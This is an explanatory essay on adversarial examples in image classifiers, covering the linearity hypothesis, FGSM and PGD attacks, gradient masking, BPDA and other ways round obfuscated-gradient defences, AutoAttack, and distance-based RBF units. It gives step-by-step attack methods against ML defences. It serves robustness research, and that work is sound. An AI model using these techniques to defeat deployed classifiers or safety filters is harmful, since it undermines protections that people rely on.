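# Whether less linear neural networks resist adversarial examples

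## What does it mean to say that a network is too linear?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and adds a pattern that people can barely see, if at all. The network then gives the photograph a different label, often with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave one of the first accounts of the effect in deep networks, and researchers have argued about its cause ever since.

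One proposed cause of adversarial examples is that networks are too linear. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that engineers build networks from parts that respond to their input in straight lines, because such parts are easy to train, and that these straight-line responses let many small changes to the input add up to a large error. If this is right, a network made of less linear parts should be harder to fool, which experimenters can test.

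### How attacks work

A classifier takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and produces a score for each class. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss L(x, y), which is high when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label y. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes x to raise the loss.

The attacker's changes must be limited, since anyone can fool a classifier by replacing a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Goodfellow and colleagues measured changes in the max norm, under which the attacker may change every input number by up to ε. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.25 allows each pixel to shift by a quarter of the full range. People notice a change of that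 size but still read the digits easily.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the cheapest attack. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input (how fast the loss would rise as each input number rises), keeps only the signs, and moves every number by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

If the loss is a linear function of the input everywhere within the attack's size limit, a single full-sized step based on the gradient does as much damage as any allowed change. If the loss curves, the gradient at the starting point may poorly predict the loss farther away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the input back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov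 and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

Both methods are white-box attacks when the attacker computes the gradients from the target's own weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the adversarial example on another model and tries it on the target. This often works. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained a substitute model with only 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon. The hosted classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples they made on the substitute.

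Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and a stated budget. The figure is nearly useless without both. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to withstand attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under white-box FGSM, 45.8% under white-box PGD with 20 steps, and 67.0% on FGSM examples transferred from an independently trained copy. Each robust accuracy is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the worst change within the budget, because a stronger attack could lower it.

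### The linear argument

Consider a single unit that multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results, giving w·x. The attacker adds a perturbation η, with no entry larger than ε in size, and the output changes by w·η. Each term of that sum is a separate problem. The largest value the attacker can get from wᵢηᵢ is ε|wᵢ|, by setting ηᵢ to ε times the sign of wᵢ. So the best perturbation is ε · sign(w), and it shifts the output by

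ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The budget for each input number stays the same however many inputs there are, while the total shift grows in proportion to their number.

For example, if a unit takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input, each weight has size 0.05 and each pixel can change by up to 0.25, an attacker can shift the unit's output by 784 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 9.8. If that output feeds a logistic function, which turns a score into a probability, the shift is enough to raise the probability from 0.7% to 99.3%. If the attacker instead picked the sign of each pixel's change by tossing a coin, every pixel would move just as far, but the contributions would mostly cancel. The average shift would be zero, with a standard deviation of √784 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.35, so the chosen perturbation moves the output 28 times as far as a typical random one.

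This explains why networks can cope with noise and still fail against an attacker. It also suggests that training on noisy images should help very little. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with random changes of ±0.25 at every pixel, FGSM with the same limit per pixel still produced an error rate of 86.2%, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

### Why engineers want straight lines

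Neural networks stack many layers of weighted sums. Between layers, each unit applies a nonlinear activation function. Without it, the stack would reduce to one linear function. The older choice is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. It is almost straight around z = 0 and almost flat at both ends. In the flat parts the unit is saturated, meaning its output barely changes when its input does.

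The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes max(0, z), so it outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, pointed out that the output of the whole network is a linear function of its input until the input changes enough to switch some unit on or off. Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013), in *Maxout Networks*, introduced the maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several linear functions. ReLU is the special case with two functions, one of them fixed at zero. They showed that a network with two maxout units can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, given enough linear pieces, so a network made of linear pieces can still be nonlinear overall. They also argued that dropout, a training method that switches off units at random, encourages maxout units to have large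 linear regions around the training data.

Steady slopes help training because the gradient for a weight in an early layer contains the product of the slopes of all the units between that weight and the output. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, and at z = 5 it is below 0.007. Five sigmoid layers in a row multiply the gradient by at most 1/1024, not counting the effect of the weights. Active ReLUs have a slope of exactly 1, so their slopes don't shrink the gradient however deep the network is.

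In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), Glorot and Bengio observed saturation during training. In a network with four hidden layers of sigmoids, the last hidden layer's outputs soon fell to near zero, where the curve is flat. This slowed learning throughout the network until the layer began to recover around epoch 100. A network with five hidden layers never recovered. Practitioners who want to use sigmoids therefore try to keep them near the straight middle of the curve. They start with small random weights, scaled down as the number of inputs to a layer grows, or use a technique such as that in *Batch Normalization* (2015), which steadies the distribution of each unit's inputs during training so that units do not get stuck in saturation. But Glorot and Bengio also warned that a network whose units are too linear will not compute anything interesting.

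### Too linear or too nonlinear?

ReLU, maxout and the LSTM (a unit for processing sequences) are designed to behave linearly, and sigmoid networks are carefully tuned to do so, which makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2014 that this linearity also makes networks easier to fool: "Ease of optimization has come at the cost of models that are easily misled." They thought the trade-off might be temporary, and hoped that better optimisation methods would one day train more nonlinear models. Their early trials had mixed results. A shallow network of radial basis function units, which respond only near a stored point, became less confident when fooled, but deep networks with enough quadratic inhibition to resist adversarial examples did not train well.

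The claim reversed the earlier view. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets of very low probability, scattered densely through the space of inputs like the rational numbers among the reals, and that the high nonlinearity of deep networks made such pockets possible. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the analogy with a rule that labels numbers as positive or negative, correctly if they are irrational and wrongly if they are rational. A number drawn at random is almost surely irrational, so testing the rule on random numbers would almost surely reveal no mistakes, even though there is a mistake arbitrarily close to every number. They noted that the analogy does not explain why training should produce so strange a rule.

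The main evidence for the linear explanation came from FGSM, an attack designed for linear models that also worked on networks. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 99.9% for softmax regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers, and 89.4% for a maxout network. The maxout network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for softmax regression. When they moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed in noticeably straight segments and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of distances, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

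I put less weight on the gap between the 99.9% and 89.4% error rates than on the straight segments. FGSM is close to the best possible attack on softmax regression but only an approximation of it on maxout, so maxout's lower error may be partly due to a weaker attack. The success of a linear attack shows that the gradient points towards a mistake, but this can also happen with a strongly curved function, so it doesn't prove that linearity causes the errors.

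The transfer of adversarial examples between models is weaker evidence that networks are too linear than it first appears. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same data resemble one linear classifier. They found that when a maxout network and softmax regression both misclassified an example made on the maxout network, they gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. But if a network resembled a linear classifier, examples made on a linear classifier should fool it too. Papernot and colleagues tested this on MNIST. Their neural network was the most resistant of the models they tested, and examples made on logistic regression, or on any other type of model, fooled it at most 38.27% of the time.

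Tanay and Griffin disputed the argument itself. The shift εmn grows with the number of inputs, but w·x does too, as long as the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, so the ratio of the two stays the same. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling either one on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, even though the larger images had more than fifty times as many pixels.

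They also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right. The classifier learned weights near zero on the left and near one on the right, so a black image scores about 0 and a white one about 5,000, with the boundary at 2,500. A max-norm perturbation of 0.25 shifts the score by at most about 1,250. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, and a person would also place that image halfway between the classes.

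This objection seems correct to me, as far as it goes. The worked example above gives the size of the shift, 9.8, but not the original image's distance from the boundary. Linearity in many dimensions makes adversarial examples possible, but whether they exist depends on where training puts the boundary. The question was still unsettled in 2021, when *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* listed both "too nonlinear" and "too linear" among the proposed explanations.

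### Unit, function and boundary

"Linear" can describe different things, one of which is the network's individual units. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear, while a less linear unit has an output that bends, saturates, jumps or depends on distance. This kind of linearity depends only on the unit's formula, so it is known before training starts.

"Too linear" can also describe the trained function near a particular input. Local linearity is how well a straight-line approximation predicts the network's output within the perturbation budget. The 2014 argument depends on this property, which a network of piecewise-linear units may lack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the exact linear pieces that a network passes through along a line, and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different pieces, with more pieces along the FGSM direction than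 along a random one. The paper treats this as refuting the linear explanation, but a line with many slight kinks can still be nearly straight, and counting the kinks does not measure how sharp they are. Comparing attacks is more informative. Mądry and colleagues found that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to reach a point close to the one PGD reaches. This no longer holds for larger budgets, and they even found adversarial perturbations that pointed against the initial gradient.

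Finally, "too linear" can describe the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces plots of a CIFAR-10 network's boundary around many randomly chosen images, and the boundary looks roughly straight within the allowed perturbation size. But each plot is a two-dimensional slice through a 3,072-dimensional space, so the boundary could curve a good deal in directions the plots don't show. Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust boundary has to be more complicated than an ordinary one because it must separate boxes of side 2ε around the data points, not just the points. When they trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every input. Larger networks with the same ReLU units did better.

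Logistic regression has a nonlinear output, a sigmoid, but its decision boundary is flat, so the linear argument applies to it in full. One such model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, had 1.6% error on clean images and 99% error under FGSM with a budget of 0.25. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, yet a large enough one can hold its output constant around every training image and change it only in between. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this, but objected that ordinary training does not push a network to do so.

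The claim that making networks easy to train makes them less robust therefore depends on two steps. Changing the unit has to make the trained function less linear near real inputs, and the less linear function has to be harder to fool. Either step can fail. For example, training may keep a curved unit on the straight part of its curve, as practitioners do deliberately with sigmoids. An experimenter can test both steps together by training two networks that differ only in their units, attacking both with the same perturbation budget, and comparing their robust accuracy and their accuracy on unaltered inputs. FGSM alone is not enough for this comparison, because it relies on the linearity that the new unit is supposed to remove.

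## How can an attack fail on a network that is not robust?

FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient of the loss, so they work only if the gradient leads towards a mistake. If it doesn't, the attack fails and the network's measured robust accuracy is high, even when there are adversarial examples well within the budget. This is called gradient masking. It is the main danger in testing less linear units, because a unit that saturates or jumps has a slope of zero or close to zero over much of its range. The attack may therefore fail on a network of such units even if the network is no more robust.

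### Multiplying the logits

An attacker could shift the output of the earlier linear classifier for MNIST images by 9.8. That output, z, is called the logit, and the logistic function turns it into a probability p. The classifier predicts the positive class when z is above zero. Suppose an image of the positive class has a logit of 5, so p = 0.993. The attacker can lower the logit to −4.8, which makes the classifier get the image wrong.

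Suppose we now multiply every logit by 100. This does not change the sign of z for any input, so the decision boundary does not move, and every adversarial example for the original classifier also fools the new one. The image's logit is now 500, and the old perturbation lowers it to −480.

The gradient does not survive so well. For an image of the positive class, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its gradient with respect to the input is

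∇ₓL = −(1 − p) ∇ₓz.

For large z, the factor 1 − p is roughly e⁻ᶻ. It was 0.0067 at a logit of 5, and at 500 it is about 10⁻²¹⁷. In exact arithmetic FGSM would still succeed, because it uses only the signs of the gradient. But most programs run networks in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 23 binary digits after the leading one. Once z reaches about 17, 1 + e⁻ᶻ rounds to exactly 1, so p equals 1 and 1 − p equals 0. A programmer can avoid that subtraction by computing 1 − p as e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), but this also gives zero at a logit of about 103, where e⁻ᶻ falls below 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, the smallest positive number in the format.

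At a logit of 500, every entry of the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged, and the measured robust accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images. Starting PGD from a random point hardly helps, because a random change typically shifts the original logit by about 0.35 or less, and that logit would have to fall from 5 to about 1 before the gradient became nonzero.

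*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 network. The network's gradients were zero at almost every pixel, and PGD found few adversarial examples. Dividing the logits by a constant, which again changed no prediction, made the gradients nonzero, and PGD then found many more.

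Defensive distillation, an early defence, also enlarged the logits. The defender trains a network, uses its output probabilities as labels for a second network of the same shape, and divides the logits by a large constant T during both rounds of training (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016). The finished network runs without the division, so its logits are T times as large (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2016). An attack that divided the logits by T again showed that the distilled network was no more secure than an ordinary one.

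Masking can occur even in an undefended network. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained standard classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. These networks have two logits, one per class, and the gap between them corresponds to z. For one image, a 20-layer network called ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8. The probability of the wrong class should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but both it and the gradient were calculated as zero. For a similar image with a gap of 36.6, the wrong class had a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient was nonzero.

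Mahmood and colleagues then attacked a ResNet-20 they had trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, using a strong version of PGD that could change every pixel to any value. When the attack used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the network's robust accuracy was 100%. When it used the difference between the two logits, robust accuracy was 0%, because the gradient of that difference does not contain the factor 1 − p. With a budget of 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale, however, the network still had 92.1% accuracy under the better attack. Masking makes a robustness measurement unreliable, but the network may still be robust at a smaller budget.

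### Obfuscated gradients and how to get round them

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design. They examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. They found three ways defences spoil gradients and a way for attackers to overcome each.

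Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. They come from operations with no useful slope, such as rounding, or from numerical errors like the one in the multiplied classifier. The attacker uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to replace the missing gradient with an approximate one.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. A gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use on the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws, a method known as expectation over transformation. One of the nine defences switched off units at random. Averaging ten gradients at each step reduced its accuracy to 0% with a budget of 0.031, or about 8 on the 0–255 scale. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% with an attack over many more random patterns than its designers had used. The designers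 had measured 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack and had considered the larger attack computationally impossible.

Vanishing or exploding gradients usually come from a long computation, such as a loop that repeatedly adjusts the image to look more like the training data before the network classifies it. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the rounds together, as it does with the layers of a deep sigmoid network. The attacker can sometimes avoid the loop by reparameterisation. If g is the loop, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g does not change, so that g(h(v)) = h(v), and searches over v instead of over images. The gradient then passes only through the classifier and h.

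BPDA is the most useful of these methods for testing units with steps or jumps. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth and passes the result to an ordinary network. The attack goes as follows:

1. Run the current image through the real defence, including the rounding, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded image in the usual way.
3. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the true gradient would end here. But rounding changes each pixel only slightly, so treat its slope as 1 and apply the same gradient to the original image.
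4. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that should raise the loss, keep it within the budget, and return to step 1.

If a defense rounds pixels to one decimal place, a pixel at 0.42 becomes 0.4. An attack that adds 0.01 per step moves it to 0.43 and then 0.44 without changing what the network receives. The loss can change only after further steps, when the pixel rounds to 0.5. This is why BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. The forward pass has to use the actual rounding, because otherwise the attacker would be computing gradients for an undefended network on an image that the defended one never receives. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective in one case and did not work at all in another. If the defense's operation changes its input substantially, the attacker needs a smooth function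 that approximates it better than the identity function does.

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, including thermometer encoding, which its designers had intended to break the linearity of networks. The attacks completely broke six of the seven within the perturbation limits used in the original papers. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. It replaces each image with a similar one from a generative network before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that the generator can produce. A perfect version of the defence would have kept these images unchanged and misclassified them, but the actual search for a similar image was too imprecise to preserve them.

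The two papers whose claims held up both used adversarial training, or training on adversarial examples. The network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, while the other network kept only 15% at half that budget.

### Warning signs

An attacker who has more information or more freedom should never do worse, because the extra options include all the old ones. Most of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list are violations of this rule:

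- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. Many small steps with fresh gradients should reach at least as high a loss as one large step, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A transfer attack, or another attack without access to the weights, beats a white-box attack. An attacker who has the weights can do everything that one without them can.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success. It could always replace the image with one from another class.
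- Success does not rise with the budget. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none. Random changes are normally far weaker than chosen ones, so a gradient that does worse than chance is misleading the attack.

PGD did the most damage to the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, followed by white-box FGSM and then transferred FGSM, which is the order expected when the attacks work properly. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked ballot classifiers with cross-entropy, one classifier had a robust accuracy of 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 but 64.7% at 16/255. A larger budget cannot make a network more robust, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples at 16/255.

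Masking can also depend on the random seed used in training. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied a popular form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on an image and on its perturbed copy. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, changing only the seed. One network had a robust accuracy of 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Another had 28.7% under PGD but 10.4% under AutoAttack, so anyone relying on PGD would have picked the worse network. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%. At these settings, seven out of ten runs had a large gap between PGD and Square Attack. An experimenter who trains one network with each kind of unit and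 compares them under PGD could easily mistake a difference caused by the seed for an effect of the unit.

Li and colleagues also used a more direct check, the first-order stationary condition. It uses the gradient at the point x′ where an attack stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. A large value means the attack stopped too early, and in their unstable runs the value rose sharply when masking began. But the estimate is proportional to the gradient, so it is zero when the gradient is zero, and the classifier with its logits multiplied by 100 would pass perfectly. The check therefore needs to be combined with an attack that does not use gradients.

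### A stable network that was not robust

Neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs) replace a stack of layers with an equation for how the network's internal values change over time. A numerical solver follows the equation in small steps, and the end point is the output. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) designed a version that they proved to be stable, meaning that a small enough change to the input can never grow large. They replaced only the first layer of a ten-layer network with it and trained the network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, its robust accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 45.2% for an ordinary network with adversarial training. It also classified 91.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 76.3% for the ordinary network.

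They then tested the new network with two more attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses differences between logits instead of cross-entropy, reduced its accuracy to 0%, and SPSA, a gradient-free attack, reduced it to 11.7%. The adversarially trained network had accuracies of 39.8% and 66.0% under the same two attacks.

Huang and colleagues attributed PGD's failure to solvers that adapt their step size to the input, which they argued disturbs the gradient. In a larger network, versions with an adaptive solver had robust accuracies between 58% and 71% under 20-step PGD, while both versions with fixed steps had 0%. This is good evidence that the adaptive solver matters, but the cross-entropy loss probably also contributed to the masking, because the Carlini–Wagner attack also uses gradients and succeeded completely.

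The stability proof gave no protection because it guarantees only that some safe distance exists around each input, and that distance may be much smaller than 0.031.

### Current practice

The usual first test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed so that nobody has to tune it for a particular defence. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss based on a ratio of differences between logits:

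−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

Multiplying all the logits by 100 scales the numerator and denominator of the loss equally, so the loss stays the same and the trick described above no longer works. The third attack, FAB, is another white-box method, and the fourth is Square Attack. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

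They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists both the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy of each model. Stronger attacks can therefore correct the first figure. A new defence should also be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of that defence.

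In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. They used BPDA both with a slope of 1 and with a second network trained to imitate the compression. At a budget of 8/255, most of the defences with less realistic reconstructions fell below 10% accuracy, while one with highly realistic reconstructions kept 21%. They argue that this remaining resistance is not masking. It may well shrink further with more steps, though, since their attacks took ten by default, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000.

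Designing an adaptive attack takes expert work, and researchers have begun to automate it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the code of published defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. Between them, the agents broke 87% of a set of defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in researchers' original code. In an earlier version of the paper (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a single agent tried 51 original implementations. It got 31 to run in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22 and carried out a working PGD attack on 11. When the gradients existed but did not help the attack, the agent never fixed the problem. These agents ran on models from 2025, and newer models probably do better.

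Other tools check for masking before they run any attack that requires a lot of computation. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that about 92% of the configurations flagged by such a check did have masking. That figure does not show how many cases the check missed, and a missed case is more dangerous than a false alarm.

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction for a given input, so it does not depend on whether any attack succeeds. But the software that produces certificates can be faulty. Talluri cites a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

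## Do radial basis function units resist?

An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A radial basis function (RBF) unit measures a distance instead. It stores a point c, called the centre, and its output falls as the input x moves away from that point:

φ(x) = exp(−β‖x − c‖²)

Here ‖x − c‖ is the straight-line distance between the input and the centre, and β sets how quickly the output falls as that distance grows. The output is 1 at the centre and close to 0 far from it in any direction. In tests published between 2014 and 2020, networks with RBF units were mostly harder to fool than ordinary ones, but the advantage tended to shrink against stronger attacks.

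RBF units differ most from dot products far from the training data. As x moves along w, w·x keeps growing, so an image unlike any digit can produce a huge output and a confident prediction. An RBF unit centred on a typical 3 has a high output only for images close to that 3. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as a trade-off between precision and recall. A linear unit responds to most members of its class but also to many other inputs, while an RBF unit responds to very little outside its class but misses many members, because moving a 3 even a few pixels sideways can put it far from the 3 on which the unit is centred.

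The slopes differ too. With β = 1, the output at distance r from the centre falls at a rate of 2r·exp(−r²), which is zero at the centre, peaks at 0.86 when r is about 0.71, and is down to 0.0007 at r = 3. An input far from the centre therefore saturates the unit, leaving almost no gradient for training to move a badly placed centre or for a gradient attack to follow.

### The 2014 test

Goodfellow and colleagues trained an RBF network with no hidden layers on MNIST. FGSM with ε = 0.25 produced an error rate of 55.4%, compared with 89.4% for their maxout network and 99.9% for softmax regression. The RBF network's average confidence was 60.6% on unaltered test images and 1.2% on its mistakes. A softmax over ten classes gives its top class at least 10%, but the outputs of RBF units need not add up to 1, so they can all be low at once. The paper does not give the network's error rate on unaltered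 images, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes were due to the attack.

The network also did well on inputs that were not digits. The experimenters generated 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. The RBF network made no errors, while the error rate was 59.8% for softmax regression and 98.35% for a maxout network, whose average confidence in its mistakes was 92.8%. This is an advantage of distance units, but it is easy to obtain because random noise is far from every digit, and the test involves no attacker.

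Goodfellow and colleagues then used the RBF network to test their explanation of transfer. If adversarial examples transfer because networks resemble the same linear classifier, a less linear model should share fewer of their mistakes. They made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and kept those that fooled it. The RBF network gave the same wrong class as maxout for 16.0% of them, and softmax regression did so for 54.6%. Much of this gap arose because the RBF network misclassified fewer of these images. When the RBF network did misclassify one, it gave the same class as maxout 54.3% of the time, while softmax regression did so for 84.6% of the images it misclassified.

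The paper does not state error rates on the transferred examples, but dividing the first pair of figures by the second gives about 29% for the RBF network and 65% for softmax regression. White-box FGSM produces a much higher error rate on the RBF network, 55.4%, as expected when gradients work properly.

An agreement of 54.3% is still high, since a model that picked one of the nine wrong classes at random would agree with maxout 11% of the time. The RBF network also matched softmax regression's class 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network's behaviour had a strong linear component. The digits themselves may account for some of the agreement, though, because a damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, whichever classifier is used.

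### Why low confidence is not enough

A classifier that cannot abstain makes an error whenever its top class is wrong, however low its confidence. By that standard, the shallow network's robust accuracy was at most 44.6%.

Low confidence is useful when the classifier can refuse to answer. Suppose a network scores each class as exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the image to the centre of that class. An image of a 3 lies 0.5 from the centre of the 3s and 3 from the centre of the 7s, so its scores are 0.78 and 0.0001. An attacker alters the image so that it lies 2.2 from the 3s and 2.1 from the 7s. The scores are now 0.008 and 0.012, so the network classifies the image as a 7 with a confidence of 1.2%. A rule that refuses any image with a top score below 0.5 would reject it. To get past the rule, the attacker has to bring the image within 0.83 of the centre of the 7s, which takes a much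 larger change.

A reject option helps only if there is another good way to handle rejected inputs, such as having a person read the digit. The system will also reject some unaltered images, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt it can cause rejections on purpose.

The 1.2% figure probably also overstates the protection. FGSM raises the loss for the correct class, and the easiest way to do that in an RBF network is to move the image away from the correct centre, which may lower every score. An attacker who knew about a rejection rule would instead move the image towards a wrong centre. The 2014 experiment did not include such an attack.

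### A distance layer on top of an ordinary network

Deep RBF networks did not train well in 2014. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, avoided the problem by using distances only in the last layer. LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from 1998, had a similar output layer before softmax became standard. In the 2018 version, an ordinary convolutional network with two layers of ReLU units turns the image into ten features, f(x). For each class k, the last layer then computes

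d_k(x) = ‖A_kᵀ f(x) + b_k‖,

where training sets the matrix A_k and the vector b_k. The class with the smallest distance wins. In the most accurate version, A_k reduces the ten features to two numbers, and the distance is the sum of their absolute values.

For an image x with correct label y, the loss is

d_y(x) + Σ_{k≠y} max(0, λ − d_k(x)).

The first term pulls the image towards the correct centre. The second pushes it away from any other centre closer than λ. The loss contains no exponential, so an image far from the correct centre still produces a useful gradient. The network classified 99.22% of MNIST test images correctly, compared with 99.06% for the same convolutional network with a softmax output.

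The network rejects an image if even the smallest distance exceeds a threshold T. Habib Zadeh and colleagues chose T so that accuracy on unaltered images fell to 98% or 95%, with rejections counted as errors. They attacked the first 100 test images with the default settings of Foolbox, a library of attacks. Each attack targeted all nine wrong digits for each image, and a rejection counted as a failed attack. They also trained some networks on images with added Gaussian noise. The table gives the average number of wrong digits reached per image, out of nine. The "raw gradient" attack follows the gradient itself instead of its signs.

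| Network | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Raw gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax output | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Softmax output, trained with noise | 2.18 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| Distance output, 98% accuracy | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.60 |
| Distance output, 98% accuracy, trained with noise | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Distance output, 95% accuracy, trained with noise | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The last row is less impressive when compared with the first. The softmax network had no defence, and FGSM changed its successfully attacked images by about 0.3 per pixel, yet the attacks reached fewer than two of the nine digits on average. FGSM also beat its iterated version, which is a warning sign of a failing attack. Without noise in training, the distance network did worse than the softmax network under iterated FGSM, although the successful changes were more than three times as large.

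A stronger attack, which uses the optimiser L-BFGS to search for a small change leading to a chosen class, gives a better estimate of the benefit. It often reached its target on both kinds of network. On the noise-trained networks, its average change per pixel (root mean square) was 0.075 with a softmax output and 0.116 with a distance output at 98% accuracy. Some of the altered digits had begun to look like the target digit. The distance output more plausibly raises the required change by about half than makes the network nearly immune.

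Even that figure is uncertain, because the average change fell to 0.108 with the stricter threshold. Any image that passes the strict threshold also passes the loose one, so tightening the threshold cannot make the smallest successful change smaller. L-BFGS must have missed smaller changes or failed on some of the harder images.

None of the attacks was designed to get past the rejection rule. The untargeted attacks pushed images away from the correct class, and the network rejected most of the results. The targeted attacks were closer to such a design, because they pulled images towards a chosen class. But an adaptive attacker would minimise d_k for a wrong class k until it fell below T, while staying within a fixed perturbation budget. This should not be hard, since d_k has a usable gradient. The features also come from ReLU layers, so the linear argument still applies to them.

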